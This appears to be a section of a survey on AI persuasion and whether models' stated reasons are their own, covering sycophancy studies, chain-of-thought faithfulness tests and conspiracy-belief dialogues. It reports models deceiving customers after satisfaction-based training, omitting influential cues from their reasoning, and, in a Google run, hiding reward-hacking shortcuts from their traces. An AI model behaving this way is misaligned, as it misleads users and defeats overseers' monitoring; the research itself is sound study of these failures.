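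### Models as judges in legal cases

Hard legal questions may have no agreed right answer, so a tester can't mark a model's decisions right or wrong. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the decisions depended on which model argued the case. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model versions, including versions of those four, acted as judge. Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side, so each should have won about half the time if the arguments made no difference.

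The arguments affected every judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Some influence is desirable, since a court that can't be persuaded doesn't give either side a fair hearing, but a party shouldn't lose only because its lawyer was worse.

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model set to do minimal reasoning, seemed the hardest judge for the better advocate to sway, because it could hardly tell which advocate was better. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, it changed 58% of its decisions. When they gave it an argument only for the side it had first decided against, it changed 82%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only 11% of its decisions when the order changed, and 7% to 11% when it received a one-sided argument, so it was more likely relying on its own view of the case.

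Seeing its earlier answer had made Gemma less likely to change it, but in the one-sided trials Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decisions more often when they were visible. With a large allowance for reasoning, Claude changed 11% of its decisions when it received only the facts and the opposing argument, and 55% when the conversation also contained its earlier decision and the argument came as the user's reply. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, because the second version had a user to agree with.

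### Reasoning and resistance

Extra reasoning often helps a model resist bad arguments. When Yang and colleagues reran two of their models with maximum reasoning, the models' concession rates on the hardest puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. The models could now solve the puzzles, so they no longer had to depend on the user.

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade each other. In the main experiment, the listener had correctly answered a multiple-choice exam question and the persuader argued for a wrong answer, so successful persuasion always meant that the listener gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Letting the listener reason before replying lowered the persuader's success rate by 3.4 percentage points when the listener received only the persuader's message, and by 10.4 points when it also received the persuader's reasoning trace.

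Showing the listener the persuader's reasoning trace raised the persuader's success rate by 21 points on average. When the persuader reasoned but the listener didn't see the trace, the results were mixed, so reasoning didn't reliably make the final message more convincing.

To find out why the traces worked, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with other text. The persuaders succeeded 46.3% of the time without a trace and 65.8% with one. Random text of the same length raised the rate to 61.6%, and repeating the conclusion raised it to 70.9%. Another model's reasoning about the same question lowered it to 32.4%, perhaps because that reasoning often contradicted the persuader's conclusion. The listeners responded to content to some extent, but length alone accounted for most of the increase from the traces. A four-way test should therefore include a message that is as long as the strong argument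 but contains no argument.

The researchers also told listeners to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims, which reduced the persuaders' success. They warn that this instruction may stop a model from accepting useful corrections.

### Training a model to resist and accept

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to train both abilities together. They had two small models argue about trivia questions and produce several replies at each turn. A reply scored well if it gave the right answer or led to right answers later in the conversation. They then trained models to prefer the high-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should keep its answer and cases where it should change it.

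Before training, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B kept 54.5% of its right answers when challenged and corrected 61.5% of its wrong ones. Training it only to resist challenges cut corrections to 13.7% and didn't help it keep right answers. Training it only to accept them raised corrections to 66.2% but lowered the share of right answers it kept to 41.7%. Training it to do both raised the share of right answers it kept to 80.4% and corrections to 68.7%. This balanced training also helped on questions from other collections, where an opponent argued for false answers. The share of those answers the model accepted fell from 60.8% to 22.7%.

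The balanced models may not have learned to judge arguments, though. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues predicted with 96% accuracy whether a smaller model with the same training would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. The model seems to have learned to choose the answer it finds more plausible. That works well for trivia, but such a model might reject an excellent argument for a surprising conclusion.

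Later results are less encouraging. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on four question sets. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers. When it received a reference note supporting the right answer, it corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. On one question set, training it to resist pressure reduced unjustified changes by 32.9 percentage points but also reduced justified ones by 53.7. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept good evidence still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

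Ma and colleagues measured only two parts of the four-way test: how the model responded to pressure when its answer was right, and to evidence when its answer was wrong. A model is probably less sure of its wrong answers, so it may change them more readily whatever it is told. It can also copy the answer from a reference note without judging whether the note supports that answer. The measure may therefore overstate how rational the justified changes were.

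### Training a model to follow Bayes' rule

Another approach is to train a model on examples of correct updating. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a task in which the model recommends one of three flights, finds out which one the customer wanted, and tries again with new flights. Over five rounds, the model should work out whether the customer cares most about price, duration, departure time or the number of stops. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that models without this training often assume everyone wants the cheapest option.

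Google's Gemma 2 9B picked the right flight 37% of the time after both one round and five, barely better than guessing. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly improved from 58% to 81% over the same rounds. After training to imitate that program, Gemma improved from 57% to 76%. After training to imitate an assistant that always picked the right flight, it improved only from 50% to 61%. The Bayesian program was often wrong in the early rounds, but Gemma could learn from its guesses how much to conclude from limited evidence, whereas the always-correct assistant's answers didn't depend on the evidence.

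Although the model was trained only on flights, the training also improved its recommendations of hotels and of real products in an online shop. These tasks are still very similar, since they all involve inferring a customer's tastes from their choices. None requires the model to judge whether a written argument is good.

Recent models may need less of this training when the probabilities are known. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein types and experiments so that a model couldn't rely on memorised facts. Models that answered directly generally broke Bayes' rule, but models that reasoned first could calculate the exact probabilities in the simpler version of the task. When they could run code, they also came close in versions with no exact solution. Ordinary arguments don't come with known probabilities, so even a model that calculates perfectly has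 to estimate how reliable the speaker is.

### Whether a model with fixed weights can change its mind

A model's numerical settings, called weights, normally stay the same throughout a conversation, and only the text it processes changes. If a user convinces the model that it is mistaken and then opens a new conversation, the model will probably make the same mistake again.

On one view, a model never changes its mind and only continues the text. In human writing, an admission of error often follows a forceful objection, so a model may write "You're right" because those words fit. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether a model has changed its belief or only says it has, and Zhao and colleagues claim only to measure which position a model adopts. *BED-LLM* (2025) adds that putting evidence into a conversation changes a model's answers but doesn't guarantee that they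 fit the evidence. In its experiments, models often gave answers that contradicted what they had already learned in the conversation.

The opposing view is that a system can revise its position within an exchange without changing its weights, if the argument alters whatever produces its later answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, found some evidence of this inside the Gemma model trained on the Bayesian program. They could read an estimate of what the customer wanted from activity in the model's middle layers, and this estimate changed as the customer made choices. When they altered the estimate directly, the model's recommendations partly changed to match. In this case, continuing the text involved updating something like a belief. The result comes from one narrow task, and a model that apologises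 to an annoyed user may not be updating anything like a belief.

A tester can check whether a model has changed its mind or only said so by seeing whether the concession affects its later answers. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested people this way, giving the students new versions of the puzzle after their discussion. Suppose a model accepts that a train doesn't stop at Hatfield, and the user then asks it to plan a journey. If the plan has the user getting off that train at Hatfield, the model only said it agreed. If it plans another route when it would previously have sent the user to Hatfield, it has changed its mind in the sense that matters to that user. The next user will still get the old answer unless the product saves what the model learned or the developer retrains it.

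## Deciding whether the reasons an AI system gives are its own

A model that answers correctly and argues well may still give reasons that had nothing to do with its answer. Suppose the woman with two cars is talking to a system run by a van dealer, who has secretly instructed it to recommend replacing the van. It does so and shows her the fuel sums. The sums are correct, but the system would have made the same recommendation whatever the results.

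Mitchell and Douglas's fourth condition requires the persuader to intend to persuade by giving reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything, and whether that matters. Experimenters have studied the narrower question of whether the reasons a system writes down had any effect on its answer.

### The people who deploy the system

The philosopher Luciano Floridi treats AI as a technology of persuasion. On this view, the dealer is the persuader and the system is his means, just as the intentions behind a radio broadcast belong to the broadcaster and not the radio. The dealer meets the fourth condition if he intends customers to change their minds because of the reasons the system gives them, but not if he only wants to sell vans and doesn't care how.

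On this view, the responsibility lies with people who can answer for it, and there may be few of them. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) worries most that a small number of powerful actors will dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the arguments people draw on when they discuss moral and political issues.

But a broadcaster usually knows what is in the script, while the dealer may never read what his system tells customers. He can intend customers to get good reasons without knowing which ones, just as an employer can when he hires an honest salesman. We can't tell from that general intention whether the system offered a particular reason because it was a good one.

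Unplanned persuasion is a harder case for this view. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that systems may persuade people even if nobody explicitly designed them to. If the woman asks a general-purpose assistant about her cars and it talks her out of replacing the hatchback, the company that made it probably had no view about her cars. Then either nobody persuaded her, which seems wrong, or we have to look for the intention in the system itself.

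### Intentions as the best explanation of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour reliably. He called this approach the intentional stance. For example, someone playing against a chess program predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Predicting them from the electronics would be hopeless.

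A tester could apply this to the dealer's system by varying the customer. Suppose it recommends the van to every customer, but offers fuel sums to those who care about fuel, crash ratings to those who care about safety, and flattery to those who care about neither. The best explanation is then that it aims to sell vans and uses whatever reasons will help. If it instead drops the recommendation whenever the sums favour the hatchback, the better explanation is that it aims to give sound advice about fuel.

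The tester could also ask the same model about the cars without the dealer's instructions. If it then recommends replacing the hatchback, it resembles a barrister defending a client she thinks is guilty. The comparison is imperfect because a barrister has one opinion that she keeps to herself, whereas a model's answers depend on the text it receives, so its answer without the dealer's instructions is not obviously what it "really" believes.

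Critics also object that the intentional stance attributes beliefs and desires too readily, since even a thermostat behaves as if it wants the room to be warm. Dennett accepted that a thermostat is a very simple case of a system with beliefs and desires. For a language model, the serious alternative to explaining its words by its beliefs and desires is that it continues the text as a salesman would. Both explanations predict the same words in many conversations, so only a varied set of tests can favour one over the other.

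### Arguing as taking on commitments

Other philosophers explain arguing without mentioning inner states. For Robert Brandom, to assert something is to commit oneself to defending it if challenged and to accepting what follows from it. Walton, who catalogued the argument schemes, worked out a similar idea with Erik Krabbe. In their account, each party to a dialogue has a store of commitments, a running record of what that party has claimed or conceded, and rules determine when the party may take something back. On both accounts, the barrister is committed to what she tells the court, whatever she privately thinks.

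On this account, the dealer's system can argue for a view that the dealer assigned to it, if it behaves as an arguer should. If it claims that replacing the van saves more fuel, it must show the calculation when the woman asks. Suppose she then says she will drive the van only 2,000 miles a year from next year. Replacing it would now save about 33 gallons a year, while replacing the hatchback would still save 100. The system has to accept this and stop recommending the van on grounds of fuel. If it changes the subject to boot space instead, it has failed to honour its commitments, and she can see this in the transcript.

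That makes the commitment account the easiest of these views for a user to apply. Its weakness is that human commitments outlast the conversation, whereas a model normally starts each conversation with an empty record. A salesman who contradicts himself from one customer to the next gets a bad reputation, but a model could argue for the hatchback an hour later. Only the company can keep a commitment from one customer to the next, for example by honouring a figure that its system quoted. A system can also choose its claims without regard to whether they are true and still defend every one of them.

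### The charge of bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshitter" for someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt adds that a bullshitter may not deceive anyone about the facts, but he misrepresents "his enterprise" by appearing to inform people when he is doing something else.

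Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit in this sense. They reasoned that developers design language models to produce text that resembles human writing, and that text can resemble human writing whether or not it is true. They objected to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations" because the word suggests that the model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, whereas the same process produces both its true and false statements.

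In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguished two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is said without concern for the truth, and hard bullshit is also meant to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They were confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. They suggested more tentatively that it produces the hard kind, because it is designed to seem concerned with truth, but that claim requires attributing intentions to it.

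David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan object that the charge of bullshit applies to everything a model writes. If a philosopher uploads a draft and gets back a useful list of real mistakes, it is odd to call that list bullshit. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, similarly asks for concepts that target specific kinds of bad output or use. Hicks and colleagues could answer that a careless speaker is often right. That is a fair answer about the speaker's attitude, but it makes the label less useful to someone deciding which outputs to rely on.

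*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* rejects the charge for a different reason, arguing that a model's outputs are continuations of text, shaped by its structure and training, rather than assertions. On this view, there is no speaker who could be indifferent to the truth. The commitment account gives a reason to doubt this, because companies offer the outputs as answers, users act on them, and users can ask the system to defend them, which is much of what makes something an assertion in Brandom's sense.

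Whether the charge of indifference to truth is accurate also depends on how developers train a model. Rewarding a model for answers that a program has checked makes it less indifferent to whether its sums are right, while rewarding it for pleasing people may have the opposite effect. So indifference to truth is probably a matter of degree and varies between models and topics. Researchers have tried to measure it.

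### Measuring indifference to truth

Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024) analysed the text statistically in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*. But it is hard to judge by wording alone, because an honest speaker and one indifferent to the truth can produce the same sentence. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead compared a model's claims with its apparent beliefs. Much as Dennett would, they credit a model with an "effective" belief (how it represents reality internally) and an "effective" intent (the outcomes it prioritises).

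To estimate the belief, they ask the model a multiple-choice question about a statement and record the probability it gives to the answer "true". They then record whether the model claims in conversation that the statement is true (1) or false (0). Their Bullshit Index is:

index = 1 − the size of the correlation between belief and claim, ignoring its sign

Suppose a model gives four statements about a van probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it tells customers that the first two are true and the others false, the correlation between its claims and its beliefs is 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it says that the 0.9 and 0.1 statements are true and the other two false, its claims have no relation to its beliefs, so the correlation is zero and the index is 1. If it says that only the two statements it thinks unlikely are true, the correlation is −0.95 and the index is again 0.05. The index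 is low here because the model is lying, and a liar, in Frankfurt's account, keeps track of the truth.

Liang and colleagues tested models in a simulated shop before and after training them on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant's private information could show whether the cheapest product had it. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, Llama 3 8B claimed the feature was present 11.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The index rose by about 0.29. The model's estimated beliefs had not become less accurate to the same degree, so its claims had mostly stopped reflecting those beliefs. Evaluators were more satisfied with the model after the training.

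The training also led to more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as when an investment adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk. After the training, paltering harmed customers' choices more than unsupported claims did. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues told several models that they served both the user and an institution with its own interests, roughly as the dealer's system does. The models then produced more paltering, unsupported claims, vague wording and empty rhetoric.

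These results show what rewarding immediate satisfaction can do to small models, and current products may behave much better. The index treats the probability of the next piece of text as a belief, and *Are language models rational?* raises doubts about doing that. The index also can't score the extreme case of a model that claims every statement is true, because a claim that never varies can't correlate with anything. The verdicts on paltering and the other styles are even less certain, since human raters agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance.

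### Planting a cue

A model can also believe its conclusion and still misreport why it reached it. The usual test is to add a cue that changes the answer and check whether the stated reasons mention it. A tester might ask which car to replace, then ask again in a new conversation and add, "My brother, who is a mechanic, would replace the hatchback." If the recommendation switches to the hatchback and the model writes only about resale values, it has left out what changed its answer. Relying on the mechanic's opinion would not have been irrational, but the stated reasons should have included it.

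In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who gave models biased prompts in 2023. Some prompts included a suggested answer, and others included worked examples whose correct answers were positioned in a pattern. These cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, applied the test to models trained to write long reasoning traces. It added six kinds of cue to multiple-choice exam questions. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left the cue out were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before the improvement levelled off.

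Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and similar cues, all pointing to wrong answers. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 cases, excluding a cue that only reordered the options. In 69.7% of these cases, another language model judged that the trace acknowledged relying on the cue. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably more faithful.

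Young also scored the same traces a second way, counting a trace as faithful if it contained certain keywords, such as "professor", and sending only the rest to a panel of three model judges.

| Planted cue | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
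| An answer key appears in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the professor's row depends on what counts as admitting an influence. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but the judge found that the reasoning relied on his opinion in only about half. A trace can mention him but appear to reach the same answer independently. The stricter count is the relevant one for deciding whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

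The cues that models acknowledged least often were an expert's opinion and their own earlier answer. These social cues are also the most likely to come up in ordinary conversation. Young cites a related study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

The rates are hard to compare across studies. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, perhaps because Young's cues were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed. Young also asked each question only once without a cue, so some answers may have changed by chance and happened to match the cue. In those cases, a trace that didn't mention the cue would be accurate. Even so, chance can't easily explain why the same models acknowledged some cues more than twice as often as others.

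### What the user sees

Users often see only the final answer, which is much less likely than the trace to mention the cue. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) breaks down 10,506 such cases. The trace alone mentioned the cue in 55.4% of them, the answer alone in 0.5%, both in about a third, and neither in 11.8%. A company that hides the trace therefore hides most of the evidence about what influenced the answer. An answer that leaves out the cue is misleading when it presents other reasons as if they had decided the matter. Leaving something out is not always misleading, since people also leave out most of what they considered.

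### Tests without a planted cue

Real conversations rarely contain sentences like "the grading system expects C", so tests that plant such cues may exaggerate the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions. The researchers asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The likely cause was a bias towards "yes" or "no", which none of the arguments would mention.

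The rates were low, at up to 13% for models in commercial use, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These results are compatible with the much higher rates of omission in Anthropic's study of the same two models. That study counted only answers that a cue had changed, while this one looked for contradictions in questions where there might be no such influence to leave out. The comparison suggests that a model's reasons are least reliable when something other than the merits influences its answer, which is mostly what someone judging a persuader wants to know about.

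The reasons a model states may have affected its answer even if it fails to mention another influence. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a hint might produce reasoning the model would otherwise reject as illogical, or act as a slight bias that builds up almost silently over many sentences. To find out which, the researchers restart the model from different points in its reasoning and see how the distribution of final answers changes. If a hint makes the model write about resale values, and writing about resale values then leads it to recommend the hatchback, the stated reason helped produce the answer, and the trace is incomplete rather than fabricated.

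Another approach is to alter the written steps. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models on mathematical problems with faults inserted into the reasoning. An arithmetic mistake lowered the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60%, so their answers depended heavily on the written steps. Unnecessary extra steps lowered accuracy by at most 6%. Larger models lost much less accuracy from the arithmetic mistakes. They may have read the faulty step and corrected it, as a careful reasoner would, or they may have reached the answer without using the step.

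### Google's accidental penalty

If a trace reveals bad reasons, a developer might be tempted to train the model not to write them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case where Google accidentally did something like this. Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts, that is, earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

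Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). At the start of training, 11.2% of the shortcuts the model took were missing from its reasoning. By the end, 36.4% were missing. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who counted the relevant words in the traces would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

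The explanation is that a model can avoid a penalty for visible shortcuts either by giving them up or by not writing about them, and only the second keeps the reward they earn. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports this explanation. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may be different in production models. Google cites the case to show why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

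The danger extends to any training that rewards a model for giving reasons people like. Suppose the dealer's developer penalised every trace that mentioned commission. The system might learn to write only about fuel while still recommending the van for the same reason as before. Chen and colleagues found that models can also leave out their reasons without any such penalty. Models trained in settings where exploiting a cue earned rewards learned to exploit it but mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

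Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning traces can be very informative even when incomplete. At the end of Google's run, the trace still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. Finding a bad reason in a trace is therefore good evidence that the system had one, but finding only good reasons is much weaker evidence that it had no bad ones.

### People misreport their reasons too

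The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the human evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In their best-known example, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. They explained their choice by features such as the knit or the feel. Nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everybody denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked.

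Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their judgements. They infer a cause from common ideas about what usually leads to such judgements, such as what makes people like stockings. Nisbett and Wilson cited experiments in which outsiders, told only about the situation, guessed much the same reasons that the participants gave. Critics reply that shoppers may have examined the pairs from left to right and settled on the last because it was no worse than the others. The position would then have affected the choice only indirectly, so it would be less surprising that nobody mentioned it. But shoppers who explained their choice by the knit would still be wrong, because every pair had the same knit.

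By the planted-cue test, the shoppers' faithfulness was zero, compared with about 70% for Young's models. The comparison favors the models, because a sentence about a Stanford professor is much easier to notice than the position of some stockings. The position patterns in Turpin and colleagues' prompts are more like the stockings, and there the models' reasoning left out the influence, just as the shoppers' reasons did. If people mostly produce reasons for others, as Mercier and Sperber theorize, we would expect such results in people, because a reason can help to justify a choice to someone else whether or not it caused the choice.

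So it would be unfair to call an AI system irrational merely because its reasons don't fully explain what caused its answer. But there is less excuse for not checking an AI system's reasons than a person's, because a tester can run a model thousands of times with one sentence changed, while nobody can return a shopper to the moment before she chose and swap the stockings. An AI system also talks to far more people than any salesman does, so an influence missing from its stated reasons may affect all of them in the same direction.

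### When sincerity matters

Whether this should worry the listener depends on what she is relying on. A proof holds whether or not its author is sincere, and so do the fuel sums once the woman has checked the mileages.

*Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) separates the arguer's state of mind from the argument in a similar way. It defines sophistry as trying to persuade an audience with an argument that the arguer knows is, or could well be, invalid or based on a false premise. One of its examples argues that if milder punishments deter crime, we should not use capital punishment, that they don't deter crime, and that we should therefore use it. The conclusion doesn't follow, because there may be other reasons against capital punishment. The argument is just as bad when an honest person makes it, though that person is not a sophist.

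The paper also describes a "lying machine" from 2010, which stored its beliefs about the world separately from its beliefs about what its audience believed. It worked out its own conclusion, what the audience should conclude if they reasoned correctly, and what they would probably conclude given common reasoning mistakes. It could then choose an argument for its effect on them. If the most persuasive argument was valid and had true premises, the audience would get a good argument from an insincere source and could safely accept it after checking it.

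Testimony is different, because the speaker's word is the evidence. If the woman can't check the new van's mileage, her reason to believe the system's figure is that the system probably wouldn't have given that figure if it were false. She loses that reason if the system would give whatever figure would help sell the van, even if the figure is correct.

Recommendations depend on sincerity in the same way. Suppose an independent adviser recommends replacing the van with probability 0.8 if that is the better choice overall, and 0.2 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the recommendation should raise the woman's confidence that replacing the van is better from 0.5 to 0.8. The dealer's system always recommends replacing the van, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay at 0.5. A recommendation implies that the adviser weighed the considerations and judged one option better,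 but the dealer's system did not weigh them.

An argument that appeals to intuition does not always depend on testimony. If a system writes that some outcome seems plainly unfair, a listener who agrees on reflection has her own reason to accept the premise. If she has no such reaction, she is relying on the system's report of one, and it is unclear whether that report describes a real reaction.

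## Finding out whether its reasons are what moved the listener

Once the woman has checked the fuel sums, she has a good reason to replace the van. But she may have changed her mind for another reason, perhaps because the system sounded sure of itself or wrote more than she cared to read. Whether Mitchell and Douglas's third condition is met depends on which reason moved her, and neither a transcript nor her own account can settle that. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers sincerely said they had chosen their stockings for the knit, which was the same in every pair.

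Nobody can rerun the listener's conversation with one thing changed, but researchers can give several hundred people one version of a conversation and several hundred others a different version, and compare the averages.

### How to design the test

1. Ask participants how strongly they hold an opinion, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Assign them to groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance.
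3. Have one group talk to a system that argues against the opinion. Have another group, the active control, talk to a system about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.
4. Ask for the rating again, and subtract the control group's change from the other group's.
5. Repeat this with versions of the conversation that each lack one suspected cause, such as facts, friendliness, personal tailoring or the knowledge that the speaker is an AI.

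The control group is necessary because ratings change even when nobody argues. If researchers admit only people who rate a belief above 50, some of them will have given an unusually high answer that day and will tend to give a lower one next time.

Step 4 shows whether the conversation changed minds, but only step 5 helps to explain why. If the effect mostly disappears without facts but remains without friendliness, the facts mattered and the friendliness wasn't necessary. This result is an average across participants, so it can't show why any particular participant changed their mind.

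### The conspiracy dialogues

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) applied the first four steps to conspiracy beliefs, which many psychologists thought evidence could hardly change. The usual view is that people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet a need, such as a need for certainty or control, so counterevidence should have little effect.

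Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into a single statement, which the participant rated. Given the participant's reasons and rating, the model then tried to talk them out of the theory over three rounds. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes.

In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second, 12.3 points more. In the first, 27.4% of the people who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The change had not measurably faded two months later. It was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

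So a short conversation can shift stubborn beliefs. But this one combined facts with politeness, fluent prose, personal attention and a speaker many people may regard as impartial, and any of these could have caused the shift.

### Removing one suspected cause at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested which parts of the conversation mattered by assigning 1,290 believers to the original dialogue or one of seven variations. Two variations changed only how the researchers measured belief, and these made no clear difference. The table shows the other results.

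| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the original. In it, the AI still said that the theory was false, but then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of the 11 September attacks. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

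The experiment also largely rules out friendliness as the main cause. When another model rated the conversations, the version without facts scored as high on building rapport as the original, yet it was far less persuasive. The version that only gave information scored much lower on rapport but was no less persuasive than the original.

But the instruction to avoid facts also replaced sources and logical argument with stories and emotional appeals, which some participants may have found irritating. The result therefore supports the combined effect of facts, sources and reasoning, without showing which of them matters. The experiment could also reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect, so it could have missed a smaller contribution from, for example, the AI's apparent neutrality.

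In a second experiment, with 903 people, some participants read a single message written for them instead of having a conversation. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full dialogue and 1.4 for a control group. The single message therefore had about four fifths of the effect of a dialogue.

Costello and colleagues also asked people in the first experiment what had persuaded them. Most mentioned facts, logic and arguments that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. These answers would be weak evidence on their own, because facts are a respectable reason to give, just as the knit was. They are stronger evidence because they agree with what happened when the researchers took the facts away.

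### When hardly any facts exist

If an AI system persuades people with facts, it should be less persuasive when it has few facts to give. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants (472 in the first study and 1,042 in the second) held conspiratorial views about the event. Some argued with an AI, some chatted with one about cats and dogs, and some read a list of 15 checked facts.

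The argument lowered belief by 7.0 points more than the unrelated chat did after the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points more after the Kirk shooting. That is roughly half the effect of the 2024 dialogues. However, the researchers used different models, and the beliefs were only days old, so people may have held them less firmly.

Because almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI spent less of its text on logic and evidence than it did in conversations about older theories. It spent more on stressing how little anyone knew, recommending reliable sources and asking open questions. It may still have persuaded people with reasons, since "Nobody has produced evidence that it was staged" is a reason to be less confident that it was staged, though not a reason to accept any other explanation. Consistent with this, the conversations lowered belief in a conspiracy without raising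 trust in the official account. Costello and colleagues suggest more simply that trust didn't rise because no clear official account existed yet.

The list of facts had an effect only about one point larger than the chat about pets. Readers of a list have to work out how each fact bears on their own theory, whereas the AI had been given their theory and could explain the connection. But the list was also static and gave readers no chance to reply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explaining that connection.

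In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the AI wrongly told people that he had not been murdered. By Mitchell and Douglas's standard, this false claim gave those people no reason. Leaving out these 34 conversations barely changed the results.

### Who the listener thinks is speaking

People might defer to an AI because they think it is neutral or all-knowing. To test this, researchers change only what they tell participants about the model.

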